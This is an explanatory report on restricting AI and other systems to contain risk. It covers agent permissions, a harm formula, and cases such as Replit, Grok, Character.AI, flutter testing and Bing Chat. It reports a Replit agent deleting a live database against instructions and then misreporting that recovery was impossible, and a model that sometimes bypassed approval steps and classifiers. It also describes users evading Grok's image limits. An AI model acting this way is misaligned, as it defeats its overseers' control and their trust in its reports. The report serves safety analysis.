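The simplest control is read-only access. The operator gives the agent a database login that can fetch records but can't change them. If the agent tries to delete a table, the database rejects the command, whether it came from a misunderstanding, a bug or hidden instructions on a web page.

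Many agents have to change things to be useful, so an operator can separate test systems from live ones. The agent works on a copy, and a person or a fixed procedure moves the finished work to the live system. A mistake then damages only the copy, as long as the agent has no login for the live system. Developers sometimes leave passwords for the live system in a settings file for convenience, and an agent that can read the file can use them to get in.

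The operator can also require a person's approval for irreversible actions. This works best when requests are rare. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and requests approval for all of them, a reviewer who gives each one 15 seconds will spend 100 minutes a day on approvals and will probably stop reading the requests. If only eight of those actions are irreversible and need approval, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40. The operator can shorten the list further by making more actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for a month.

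A permitted action isn't necessarily sensible, and permissions can be dangerous in combination. An agent allowed to read a mailbox and send messages can forward a confidential contract to a stranger without exceeding either permission.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered it. The instruction was only text in a conversation and did not remove the agent's ability to delete the data.

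Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Over the following weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. Masad pointed out that customers could already restore a project from a backup. Separating the databases was the most important of these measures because it doesn't rely on the agent following instructions. Customers still have to move changes to the live system, so the risk is concentrated in that step, where a person can check it.

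Agents have become much more capable since then, and some now get around the limits themselves. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could still sometimes bypass approval steps and the classifiers that decide which actions an agent may take without asking. When given an impossible task, the model was much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its test environment, but the company conceded that it had tested fewer such tasks than it wanted. In its August risk report, the company had already raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

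Unlike a car, an agent that is blocked from finishing a task may try other ways until one works, so an operator should assume that it will eventually try every login and tool it can reach. An approval step that runs on the same machine as the agent, under an account the agent can use, is a weaker safeguard than keeping the database on another machine and never giving the agent permission to delete from it.

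## Measuring whether a restriction contains the risk

An operator can draw a boundary well, enforce it strictly and still prevent much less harm than it expected. Some of the harm may occur under conditions the operator never excluded. Some of the excluded activity may continue anyway, and people who lose a service may switch to a more dangerous one.

### The harm that remains

Set the harm that would have occurred without the restriction at 1. Let *h* be the share of that harm that arises in the excluded conditions, and let *l* be the leakage, the share of excluded activity that still takes place. Displacement, *d*, is the share of the prevented activity that moves elsewhere. Finally, *r* is the harm that each unit of this activity does in its new setting, relative to the harm it did in the excluded conditions. The harm left is then:

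$$(1-h) + h \times l + h(1-l) \times d \times r$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the provider of an image generator blocks edits to photographs of real people, which accounted for 80% of the harm. One edit in ten still gets through. Of the blocked edits, 70% move to another tool, where each does 30% as much harm because fewer people see the result.

| Source of the remaining harm | Calculation | Share of the original harm |
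|---|---|---|
| Uses that the provider never excluded | 1 − 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Edits that get through | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Edits that move to another tool | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 0.43 |

Harm has fallen by 57%, not 80%. The provider's logs contain nothing about the other tool, so its own figures look better. It could truthfully publish that, on its own service, edits of real people have fallen by 90% and harm by 72%.

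The fall in harm can also be written as *h*(1 − *l*)(1 − *dr*). Because the three factors multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the fall. Perfect enforcement would increase the fall only from 57% to 63%, while preventing all displacement would increase it to 72%. If *dr* is more than 1, the restriction increases total harm, and stricter enforcement increases it further. In the example, this would happen if the other tool did 1.5 times as much harm per edit instead of 30% as much.

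Displacement matters much less for some systems. In the earlier example of a robotaxi company that bars its cars from freeway work zones, a mile on city streets had 0.2% of the expected harm of a mile in a work zone. Even if every barred trip moved to city streets, the added city driving would hardly change total harm.

The formula assumes that leaked activity is as harmful as the rest of the excluded activity. It may well be more harmful, since the people who get past a block tend to be the most determined. A baseline taken from just before the restriction also tends to overstate its effect, because operators usually impose restrictions after an unusually bad week and some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

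### A smaller fleet with the same fault

On August 17, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, collided with a fire truck in San Francisco. State regulators had allowed Cruise to operate throughout the city at all hours about a week earlier. The California DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet until an investigation was complete and the company had taken corrective action (Fox Business, *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*). Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night (Transport Topics, *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*).

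On October 2, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise said its car could not have avoided the collision, but then misread it as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it. She survived. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had struck her, and made an error about its own position. Without those errors, it should have made an emergency stop. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

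The cap left the failure rate per mile unchanged, as any restriction does. Suppose the full fleet would have had a crash like this once a year on average. Over the 45 days between the DMV's request and the crash, the chance of one would have been about 12% with the full fleet and 6% with half of it. The cap therefore reduced the risk, and a single crash doesn't prove otherwise. But it couldn't rule out such a crash, and it gave Cruise no reason to examine how its cars behaved after a collision.

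A more targeted restriction probably would not have done better. A restriction based on the August crash would have kept the cars away from emergency vehicles, which would not have prevented the October crash. That crash involved a pedestrian thrown from another lane, which nobody could have listed as a condition to avoid. Fleet caps are more useful against failures that grow faster than the fleet, such as a backlog of requests to remote assistants during a storm.

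### Limits on Grok's image editing

Leakage can occur even when a rule is clear. In May 2026, for example, a Waymo car reached floodwater in Atlanta while a flood restriction was in force. Outsiders can often test language models and image generators for leakage, and many did so after X, Elon Musk's social media platform, restricted its chatbot Grok in January 2026.

Anyone could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph and post the result in a public reply. On December 31, 2025, Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests to undress women and children soared. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering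 Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65% using a broader definition that included men and children.

On January 8, X limited image generation by the account to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). This limit applied to paying users too. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also introduced blocks by location.

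According to Conger and colleagues, Grok's public account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* called the safeguards flimsy because they stopped obvious requests but not creative ones.

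Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January. With so few prompts, this drop from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so X could have enforced a stricter boundary with existing technology.

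The largest study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), came later and sampled about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27. Among 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image, an AI model flagged likely cases of a user explicitly asking for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complying. A person checked every flagged case, and about 3% of the 50,041 conversations were confirmed. Cases appeared throughout the period, and nearly a quarter of the targets seemed to be private individuals, although the model often misjudged whether someone was a public figure.

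The researchers do not conclude from this 3% that the limits worked, even though the estimates from early January were 41% and 65%. They had no comparable sample from before the limits, and they counted only explicit requests concerning real people, whereas the January estimates included any image that looked sexual. Some of the January surge would also have faded without any restriction. Reuters found that the flood of public images had stopped, so exposure on the account almost certainly fell, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

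None of these figures measures the leakage in the formula either. Calculating it would require knowing how many forbidden edits people would have made without the limits. The Reuters tests measured how often the chatbot complied with prompts that reporters chose, but not how many members of the public make such requests. Fontana and colleagues examined only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so most refusals would be missing from their sample. X could count both attempts and successes in its own records.

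The study does suggest how users get past the restriction. Only 5% of the confirmed cases involved swapping clothes for swimwear, which X's announcement had specifically mentioned. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60% of cases and for some other kind of sexualised outfit in 54%, and many cases fell into both groups. We would expect this pattern if users had switched from the forbidden swimwear to other outfits, but there is no earlier breakdown to confirm it.

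A small number of users also accounted for much of the leakage. Of the 839 people who made these requests, 170 did so more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for a fifth. X could have removed about a fifth of the cases in the sample by blocking nine accounts, provided their owners didn't open new ones.

Other findings are harder to interpret. Desmarais (2026) reported a think tank's finding that the overwhelming majority of a sample of Grok content from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of that content may have shown invented adults, which the limit on editing images of real people did not forbid. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician on Grok's website. The company had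 not removed them, but some may have been made before the limits took effect. Clubic also reported that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, which is clearer evidence that prohibited content was still getting through.

### Google's health summaries

A restriction on exact phrases can fail when a user rewords the question. In January 2026, the Guardian found that AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. The ranges did not account for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease might have concluded that they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for two questions, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. When the Guardian typed "lft reference range", a summary still appeared, according to the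 Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*.

TechBriefly (2026) reported that the news site TechCrunch tried the reworded queries several hours after the Guardian published this and saw no summaries. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported that the original two questions still produced none two days later. Google had apparently closed the gaps that the Guardian found, but these checks are little evidence about rewordings that nobody had reported. Google also continued to offer AI Mode, its chatbot version of search, so a user could put the same question to a different AI product.

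Google left in place other summaries that the Guardian had criticised, which covered cancer and mental health. It said they linked to reputable sources and included guidance on when to seek expert advice. In the formula, *h* was probably small. Even with no leakage, a restriction on liver tests could not affect errors about cancer.

A tester could measure this kind of leakage by writing several hundred rewordings in advance and keeping half of them secret from the company. If none of 300 secret rewordings produced a summary, the true leakage rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 1%. Google could measure the risk better because it knows how often people type each version, and a leak on a common phrase matters far more than one on a phrase that only a journalist would try.

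### Where Character.AI's teenagers went

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of invented characters. On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits and the suicide of a 14-year-old user, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with these characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited these conversations to two hours a day, then ended them on November 25.

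Some minors still got in, because the rule depended on knowing each user's age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service, says that weak enforcement made it easy to sign up with a false age. Its evidence that minors got in is anecdotal.

More is known about displacement, mainly from the developers who benefited. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit after the ban, and small companies went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and that his core users were 16 to 25. The developer of OpenCharacter said his first 10,000 users came from a few Reddit comments and some paid influencers, and that users arrived almost immediately from Character.AI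 communities.

Many of these services check age only with a tick box. OpenCharacter let users connect AI models whose safeguards had been removed. Some developers could read users' private conversations, including those on Seewa AI, which falsely told users that all conversations were encrypted. A teenager who moved to one of these services may well have faced more harm per hour than before.

Nobody has counted how many teenagers moved from Character.AI to smaller services, and whether the ban helped depends on that number. If an hour on a small service does twice as much harm as an hour on Character.AI did, the ban reduces harm only if less than half of the lost activity moves there. The developers' figures don't show how many moved, because Seewa had fewer than 400 users and OpenCharacter's 100,000 include adults and people who never used Character.AI. Some teenagers presumably spent the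 time on something harmless, but they are much harder to find than those who asked for alternatives on Reddit.

The ban may also have caused harm directly, which the formula leaves out. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases since 2023, including this ban, in which a company changed or withdrew an AI companion. They compared posts on related Reddit forums before and after each case, allowing for existing trends and for changes in other forums. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately afterwards. Several of these increases were larger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company offered no help with the transition.

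This result probably overstates the average effect, because the researchers included a change only if users had lost their companion completely or the change had provoked a documented negative reaction. Forum posts are also evidence of how members write, not of how many people came to harm. Still, companies can easily act on the finding by giving users more warning and practical help. Users received no adequate warning in 20 of the 30 cases, and in 22 they received no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. Character.AI gave almost four weeks' notice. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users accepted stronger protection for minors but wanted time to adjust and an alternative, because they had relied on the chatbots to cope.

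### The warning on antidepressants

The aftermath of one restriction in medicine is much better documented, but researchers still disagree about it. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered its strongest type of warning on antidepressants for children and adolescents, later extending it to young adults. The agency had pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide.

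The warning still allowed doctors to prescribe the drugs, but it was meant to make them more careful and encourage them to monitor patients closely. The fear was that depressed teenagers would instead go untreated, and that this would be more dangerous than the drugs.

*Early Evidence on the Effects of Regulators' Suicidality Warnings on SSRI Prescriptions and Suicide in Children and Adolescents* (Gibbons et al., 2007) seemed to confirm the fear. It reported that prescriptions of the most common antidepressants for young people fell by about 22% after the warnings. The US youth suicide rate rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that much of the fall in American prescriptions came after the rise in suicides, so it could hardly have caused it. A simple before-and-after comparison can lead to this kind of mistake.

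*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) used a stronger design, an interrupted time series. Lu and colleagues projected the pre-warning trend forward and measured how far the later figures departed from it. Their data came from 11 health plans covering about 7.5 million people between 2000 and 2010.

| Age group | Antidepressant use, second year after the warnings | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs |
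|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | Down 31% | Up 22% (95% interval 5% to 39%) |
| Young adults | Down 24% | Up 34% (27% to 40%) |
| Older adults | Down 15% | Up 5% (down 7% to up 17%) |

The researchers treated the poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. The increases were small in absolute terms, at about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. Deaths by suicide did not change in any age group.

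The dispute is mainly about whether poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a good proxy for suicide attempts. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014) argued in a reply that they are a poor one, and that national data on self-harm showed no corresponding rise. The measure misses attempts by other means and includes some accidents. Its defenders can answer that these errors also existed before the warnings, so they would not by themselves cause a sudden change in trend. However, they could cause one if doctors started recording poisonings differently or if young people began using different drugs.

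In a systematic review in *Health Affairs*, Soumerai and colleagues (2024) selected the 11 studies with the strongest designs and concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and been followed by more poisonings and suicides. Soumerai was also an author of the 2014 study, so the review isn't a fully independent check. The evidence that treatment fell is strong, but it is weaker for the claim that more young people died as a result, because suicide is rare and many other things affect it.

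Prescriptions for older adults fell even though the warnings did not cover them. The effects of an AI restriction can also spread beyond its stated boundary when people hear only that a product is dangerous. The fall also means that older adults were a poor comparison group. A researcher studying how a restriction affected teenagers on a chatbot might compare them with adults on the same service, but publicity about the restriction could change the adults' behaviour too.

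### Faults that no boundary contains

Restrictions work because failures cluster in particular conditions. If a fault is equally common in all conditions, excluding some of them only reduces how often people encounter it.

Suppose a model misleads its user in one task out of every thousand, whatever the task. The provider excludes 30% of tasks, leakage is 10%, and users take 70% of the prevented tasks to another product built on the same model. Since the fault is just as common there, *r* is 1. Under the formula, harm falls by about 8%, while the provider gives up more than a quarter of its service. A general tendency to deceive, or to game a task instead of doing it, would be a fault of this type. Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1 sometimes bypassed approval steps may describe another, because almost any kind of work can include an approval step.

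An operator can check whether a restriction contains the risk by comparing failure rates inside and outside the conditions it plans to exclude. If the rates are similar, either it has chosen the wrong conditions or the failures aren't concentrated in any conditions it could exclude. The comparison requires a lot of data, and the data can be misleading. For example, a model that behaves better when it detects a test will seem safest in the conditions people test most.

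Removing an agent's permissions can reduce the harm each failure causes, but it doesn't make the agent more honest, so the provider still needs to repair or replace the model.

### What a leaky restriction is worth

Even a crude restriction can be useful because it can be imposed quickly. Suppose a repair will be ready in 60 days, and an operator could either cut harm by 57% today or spend 30 days designing a restriction that cuts it by 80%. Before the repair arrives, the crude restriction would prevent 34 days' worth of harm and the better one would prevent 24. Imposing the crude restriction today and replacing it after 30 days would prevent 41. X's decision to limit Grok's image generation to paying users was crude, since those users could continue as before, but it quickly reduced the number of images while the company worked on a more specific restriction.

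Restrictions are also easier to reverse than most repairs. An operator that excluded the wrong conditions can restore them within hours, whereas a retrained model may have new faults that take months to find. But some effects of a restriction persist after it ends. A teenager who has switched to an unregulated companion app may not come back when the original service reopens.

If failures continue after a restriction, that also suggests the operator suspected the wrong cause or the system is still operating outside the boundary. Waymo had a warning of this kind in 2026, when its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes.

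### What an operator should publish

Officials often have to judge a restriction from its announcement. After X announced its limits on Grok, the British regulator Ofcom welcomed them, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on the chatbot. Meanwhile, Reuters was getting sexualised images from Grok with four out of five prompts. The European Commission was more cautious and opened an investigation.

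An operator could give outsiders a way to check by publishing figures for each term of the formula.

| Term | What the operator should publish | What outsiders can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm in the excluded conditions, *h* | Incidents and exposure in each condition, excluded or not, for several months before and after | Count incidents in the news, without knowing the exposure |
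| Leakage, *l* | Weekly attempts, blocks and known successes, for every product that offers the function | Try test prompts, or sample public posts |
| Displacement, *d* | Changes in the use of its other products and features, and the number of accounts that fell silent | Use surveys, website traffic and app downloads |
| Relative harm, *r* | Incident rates wherever activity has increased | Collect reports from users, doctors and the police |

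The operator should also publish the exact rule, the products it covers and the time it took effect. X's announcement covered the Grok account but not the app or the website, which a reader could easily have missed. The definition of an incident has to stay the same before and after the restriction, or the operator can reduce the count by changing the definition. For classifiers, the operator should report the miss rates of the old and new versions and how many harmless requests each blocked.

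Weekly totals do little to help attackers or expose users, two objections companies can raise to publishing such figures. More sensitive material, such as samples of blocked requests, could go to an independent auditor or to researchers under confidentiality rules. European law already lets qualified researchers request public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. X refused such a request from AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, in June 2025, according to the group's *Sexualized images on X*. It also refused Fontana and colleagues later that year, so they collected their sample through accounts they created for the purpose, probably in breach of X's rules.

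A company's own risk reports can leave out the product at issue. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three annual reports X has published under the Act assessed Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk and its own controls as adequate. Vergnolle wants the Commission to make clear that platforms can't leave out integrated services at will.

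No operator can measure displacement to its competitors, so regulators or independent researchers have to do it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has cited estimates of 46 to 91 million visits a month from UK users to 110 AI companion sites. A regulator that collected such totals every month, with users' ages where possible, could see whether teenagers were leaving these services altogether after a ban or just switching between them.

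## Widening again in steps, as flight test does

While an operator keeps its system out of certain conditions, it learns very little about how the system would now behave in them. At some point it has to let the system back in with less evidence than it would like, while limiting the harm a mistake could do. Flight-test teams face this problem whenever they expand a new aircraft's envelope. Their usual method is build-up, in which they take small steps and use the data from each to decide whether to take the next.

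### How flutter testing works

Build-up is particularly systematic in tests for flutter, a vibration that can tear off a wing. A wing bends and twists slightly in flight, and each movement changes the force of the air on it. At ordinary speeds, the air takes energy out of these movements and they die away. Above a certain speed, the bending and twisting can reinforce each other so that the air adds energy, and the vibration may grow until the structure breaks. The propeller wobble that broke the Electras' wings was a form of flutter.

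Engineers watch the damping, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away. With a damping coefficient of 3%, each cycle is about 9% smaller than the one before, so the vibration halves in about seven cycles. At zero damping, a vibration continues indefinitely, and below zero it grows. Flutter begins at the speed where damping reaches zero, but engineers can measure damping at much lower speeds, where the aircraft is in little danger.

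A NATO handbook edited by Stoliker (1995), *Introduction to Flight Test Engineering*, describes the procedure, which in outline is as follows:

1. Engineers calculate the speed at which flutter should begin and check their model in a wind tunnel.
2. They shake the aircraft on the ground to measure its natural frequencies, and correct the model.
3. A pilot flies at a speed well below the predicted limit, usually starting at high altitude, where the thin air exerts less force. Moving control surfaces, vanes or tiny explosive charges set the structure vibrating.
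4. Engineers measure the damping, compare it with the prediction and update the prediction if necessary.
5. If the results make sense, they clear the next speed. The steps get smaller as the aircraft approaches the limit.

US rules require manufacturers to show that a large airliner is free from flutter at speeds up to 15% above its design dive speed, according to the FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024). The force of the air rises with the square of the speed, so this margin allows for about 32% more force. Flight tests go only as far as the demonstrated dive speed. Engineers cover the rest with calculations that they have checked against tests, so the margin depends on a model good enough to trust beyond the tested speeds.

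Under the handbook's rules, the team should stop well before anything breaks. If damping falls faster than expected, the team takes smaller steps or ends the test, and it should never let the damping coefficient drop below 3%. A vibration record that becomes smoother and more regular is another warning, because it may mean one motion is taking over. If the measurements differ significantly from the prediction, the team stops testing until somebody has explained the difference. The plan lists who can halt the tests, and the pilot always can. For airliners, the FAA sets no minimum damping in flight tests, but it expects the manufacturer to look for a clear trend as speed rises, and to fly more test points if it can't find one.

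Live telemetry lets the team apply these rules during a flight. The aircraft radios its measurements to a control room, where specialists can analyse one test point before the pilot moves to the next. According to Hashii and Thompson's *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, the engineers there either check that the aircraft stays within its limits or use the latest data to predict how it will behave at the next point. Hashii and Thompson also suggest team discussions at planned "stop and consider" points, for example after tests at 80% of the design load and before any at 100%.

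### Predicting the limit from a safe distance

A team can predict a limit by extending the trend in its measurements or by using a theoretical model. Researchers rarely learn which works better, because few flight tests reach the speed at which flutter begins. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compared five methods on an expendable structure.

The Aerostructures Test Wing was an 18-inch-long fibreglass and foam wing that weighed 2.66 pounds and had a boom at its tip. NASA mounted it on an F-15 fighter and flew it four times in April 2001. The pilot held each of 21 test points while the team recorded 30 seconds of vibration caused by turbulence and 60 seconds of vibration caused by built-in actuators. On the last flight, at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, flutter destroyed the wing at about 460 knots.

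Four of the methods relied on flight data alone. The simplest fitted a curve to the damping at each speed and extended it to zero damping. The fifth, called the flutterometer, started from a theoretical model, used the flight data to estimate how wrong the model might be, and calculated the lowest speed at which flutter could begin given that error. The table shows each method's predictions from three altitudes at a single Mach number.

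| Mach number | Reference flutter speed, feet per second | Four methods based on data alone | Flutterometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 660 | 591, 664, 732; no valid answer from one | 652 |
| 0.60 | 705 | 657, 696, 715; no valid answer from one | 697 |
| 0.65 | 749 | 2,867; no valid answer from three | 741 |
| 0.70 | 791 | 751, 780; no valid answer from two | 782 |
| 0.75 | 832 | 806, 837, 843; no valid answer from one | 821 |
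| 0.80 | 871 | 870, 882, 884, 886 | 852 |

At Mach 0.65, three of the data-based methods produced no valid speed, and the fourth gave a speed almost four times too high. At Mach 0.80, all four were within 2% of the reference. The flutterometer was between 1% and 2% too low throughout. Its error was slightly larger at the end because it did not use the high-speed data to improve its underlying model.

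Lind found a similar pattern when he used all the test points in order of speed. The data-based predictions were too scattered to trust below about 350 knots, but above that they converged on 460 knots. They were scattered mainly because damping showed no trend towards instability until the wing neared 350 knots, about three quarters of the speed that destroyed it. A team that saw steady damping up to 300 knots could not have judged from those measurements how close the limit was. The low-speed data were also poor, and only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping value. The flutterometer's prediction dropped slightly after the first test point and then stayed the same.

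The comparison probably makes the flutterometer look better than it is. The wing reached flutter only near Mach 0.8, so the reference speeds in the other rows also come from a model, and the small errors there partly measure how well one calculation agrees with another. The test also used a single small wing, whose predicted flutter speed was very sensitive to how its mass was distributed. In the last row, which is the most reliable, three of the four data-based methods gave predictions that were slightly too high, which is the dangerous direction. Lind suggests using the conservative model at low speeds and relying more on the data as the aircraft nears the predicted limit.

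### The Gulfstream G650, 2011

Build-up depends on people stopping when they get an unexpected result. On April 2, 2011, a test crew at Roswell, New Mexico, was practising take-offs in Gulfstream's new G650 business jet with one engine throttled back. The right wing stalled during lift-off and its tip hit the runway. The aircraft slid into a concrete structure and burned, killing two pilots and two engineers.

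A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Close to the ground, this happens at a smaller angle than higher up. According to the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), Gulfstream had predicted that the wing would stall at 13.1 degrees and had set the stall warning to 12.3. The wing stalled at about 11.2 degrees, so the crew received no warning beforehand.

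The same wing had dropped on two earlier flights. In November 2010, it stalled at 11.6 degrees, below the 12.2 degrees that Gulfstream then predicted. The team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far and repeated the test at once. On March 14, 2011, the wing stalled again, at 11 degrees. The lead test engineer suspected a stall, but he and a senior pilot ruled it out because the angle was below the predicted stall angle, even though the drop was evidence against that prediction.

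They instead blamed a sideways movement of the aircraft, made worse because the yaw damper, which steadies the nose from side to side, was switched off. Gulfstream suspended take-off tests with one engine throttled back until it had corrected the yaw damper. The restriction was sensible but addressed the wrong cause, and after Gulfstream lifted it, the crash happened on the next flight to attempt these take-offs.

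The safety margin had also shrunk. A week before the second wing drop, engineers raised the threshold for the stall warning because it kept going off and spoiling test runs. In the conditions of the accident, this cut the margin below the predicted stall angle from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. The old setting would not have warned the crew in time either. It corresponded to 11.6 degrees and the wing stalled at 11.2, so the prediction was wrong by more than the original margin.

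Gulfstream had commercial reasons to continue. It had guaranteed that the jet could take off within 6,000 feet, which required lower take-off speeds than the aircraft could achieve. Every completed take-off on the day of the crash was 4 to 12 knots too fast, so the pilots tried raising the nose further and earlier. The day before, the lead test engineer had told them in a briefing to abandon a run if the nose reached 11 degrees early in the take-off. Two runs before the crash, the nose reached 11 degrees about half a second after lift-off. An engineer watching the telemetry remarked that the pitch was "a little high", a pilot explained why, and the tests went on. Nobody had written the limit on the test cards, and Gulfstream's staff disagreed about when it applied.

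The NTSB contrasts this with the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, which says that after an unexpected result "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained". Gulfstream had investigated similar events while developing two earlier jets. After the G650 crash, it suspended this type of testing for almost nine months.

### The F-35 after its engine fire

The US military grounded its F-35 fighters after a single failure, then let them fly again under limits that it relaxed in stages. On June 23, 2014, an F-35A's engine caught fire during take-off at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The military grounded the fleet on July 3 and cleared it for limited flight in mid-July. According to U.S. Pacific Command, the limits were to remain until engineers had identified and corrected the root cause. The U.S. Air Force's *F-35 returns to limited flight, officials rule out Farnborough*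 gives the original limits, and Defense Daily's *DoD Relaxes Some F-35 Flight Restrictions* describes the first relaxation.

| Stage | Aircraft | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Return to flight, July 2014 | Whole fleet | Mach 0.9, loads from −1 to 3 g, angle of attack up to 18 degrees, engine inspection after three flight hours |
| First relaxation | Test aircraft | Mach 1.6 and 3.2 g, still 18 degrees |
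| Next relaxation | 20 test aircraft | Inspection after six flight hours |
| February 2015 | Test aircraft | Remaining restrictions due to end |

The military nearly doubled the permitted speed of the test aircraft while hardly changing the permitted load. This fits the cause that the programme's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, described in October. DoD News' *F-35 engine fix coming* reports that the engine's fan had rubbed too hard against its lining during manoeuvres several weeks before the fire. The blades overheated and tiny cracks formed. Damage could exist for weeks before an engine failed, so frequent inspections gave mechanics a chance to find it. The inspections served much the same purpose as damping measurements in a flutter test.

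Officials eased restrictions on the test aircraft first, partly because they were older, while the other 79 aircraft kept the three-hour inspections. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight Restrictions on Test F-35s Eased* reported that officials considered the test aircraft's engines "broken in" and thought the problem would already have appeared in them. Like the argument for letting older Osprey gearboxes fly with fewer limits, this reasoning holds only if the fault tends to show up early. But engineers also monitor test aircraft from a control room during flight, which made these aircraft a good choice for checking that assumption.

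The limits slowed the F-35's test programme for the rest of the year. In January 2015, the Pentagon's testing office reported that the restrictions on flight tests would end in February, according to Hilltop Times' *Flight restrictions on F-35 since June will be lifted* (2015).

### Uber's test cars and Bing Chat

Companies have also brought AI systems back in steps. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. It was dark, the car was travelling at about 40 mph, and the only person on board was a safety operator who had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there.

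Uber's cars began driving themselves again that December, in Pittsburgh. They drove a loop of about a mile between company offices, at no more than 25 mph, in daylight and dry weather, with two employees in front. These limits ruled out the speed, the darkness and the single operator involved in the crash. Uber had also removed a one-second delay before hard braking, which its engineers had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had switched Volvo's own emergency braking back on, which the engineers had disabled while the car drove itself.

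California gave Uber a new testing permit in February 2020, but the pandemic soon halted road tests. That December, Uber agreed to sell the self-driving unit to its competitor Aurora. Uber had not resumed public rides by then, so the staged return never reached the conditions that would have tested it properly. A year of careful driving around Pittsburgh was weak evidence of how the cars would perform on a fast road at night.

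Microsoft widened Bing Chat's limits much faster. Soon after the chatbot's launch in February 2023, users found that it could become hostile or declare its love for them in long conversations. On February 17, Microsoft limited each user to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. Microsoft said that most people found what they wanted within five turns, so the limit prevented the riskiest conversations without inconveniencing users much. Four days later it raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, and by June it allowed 30 turns per conversation.

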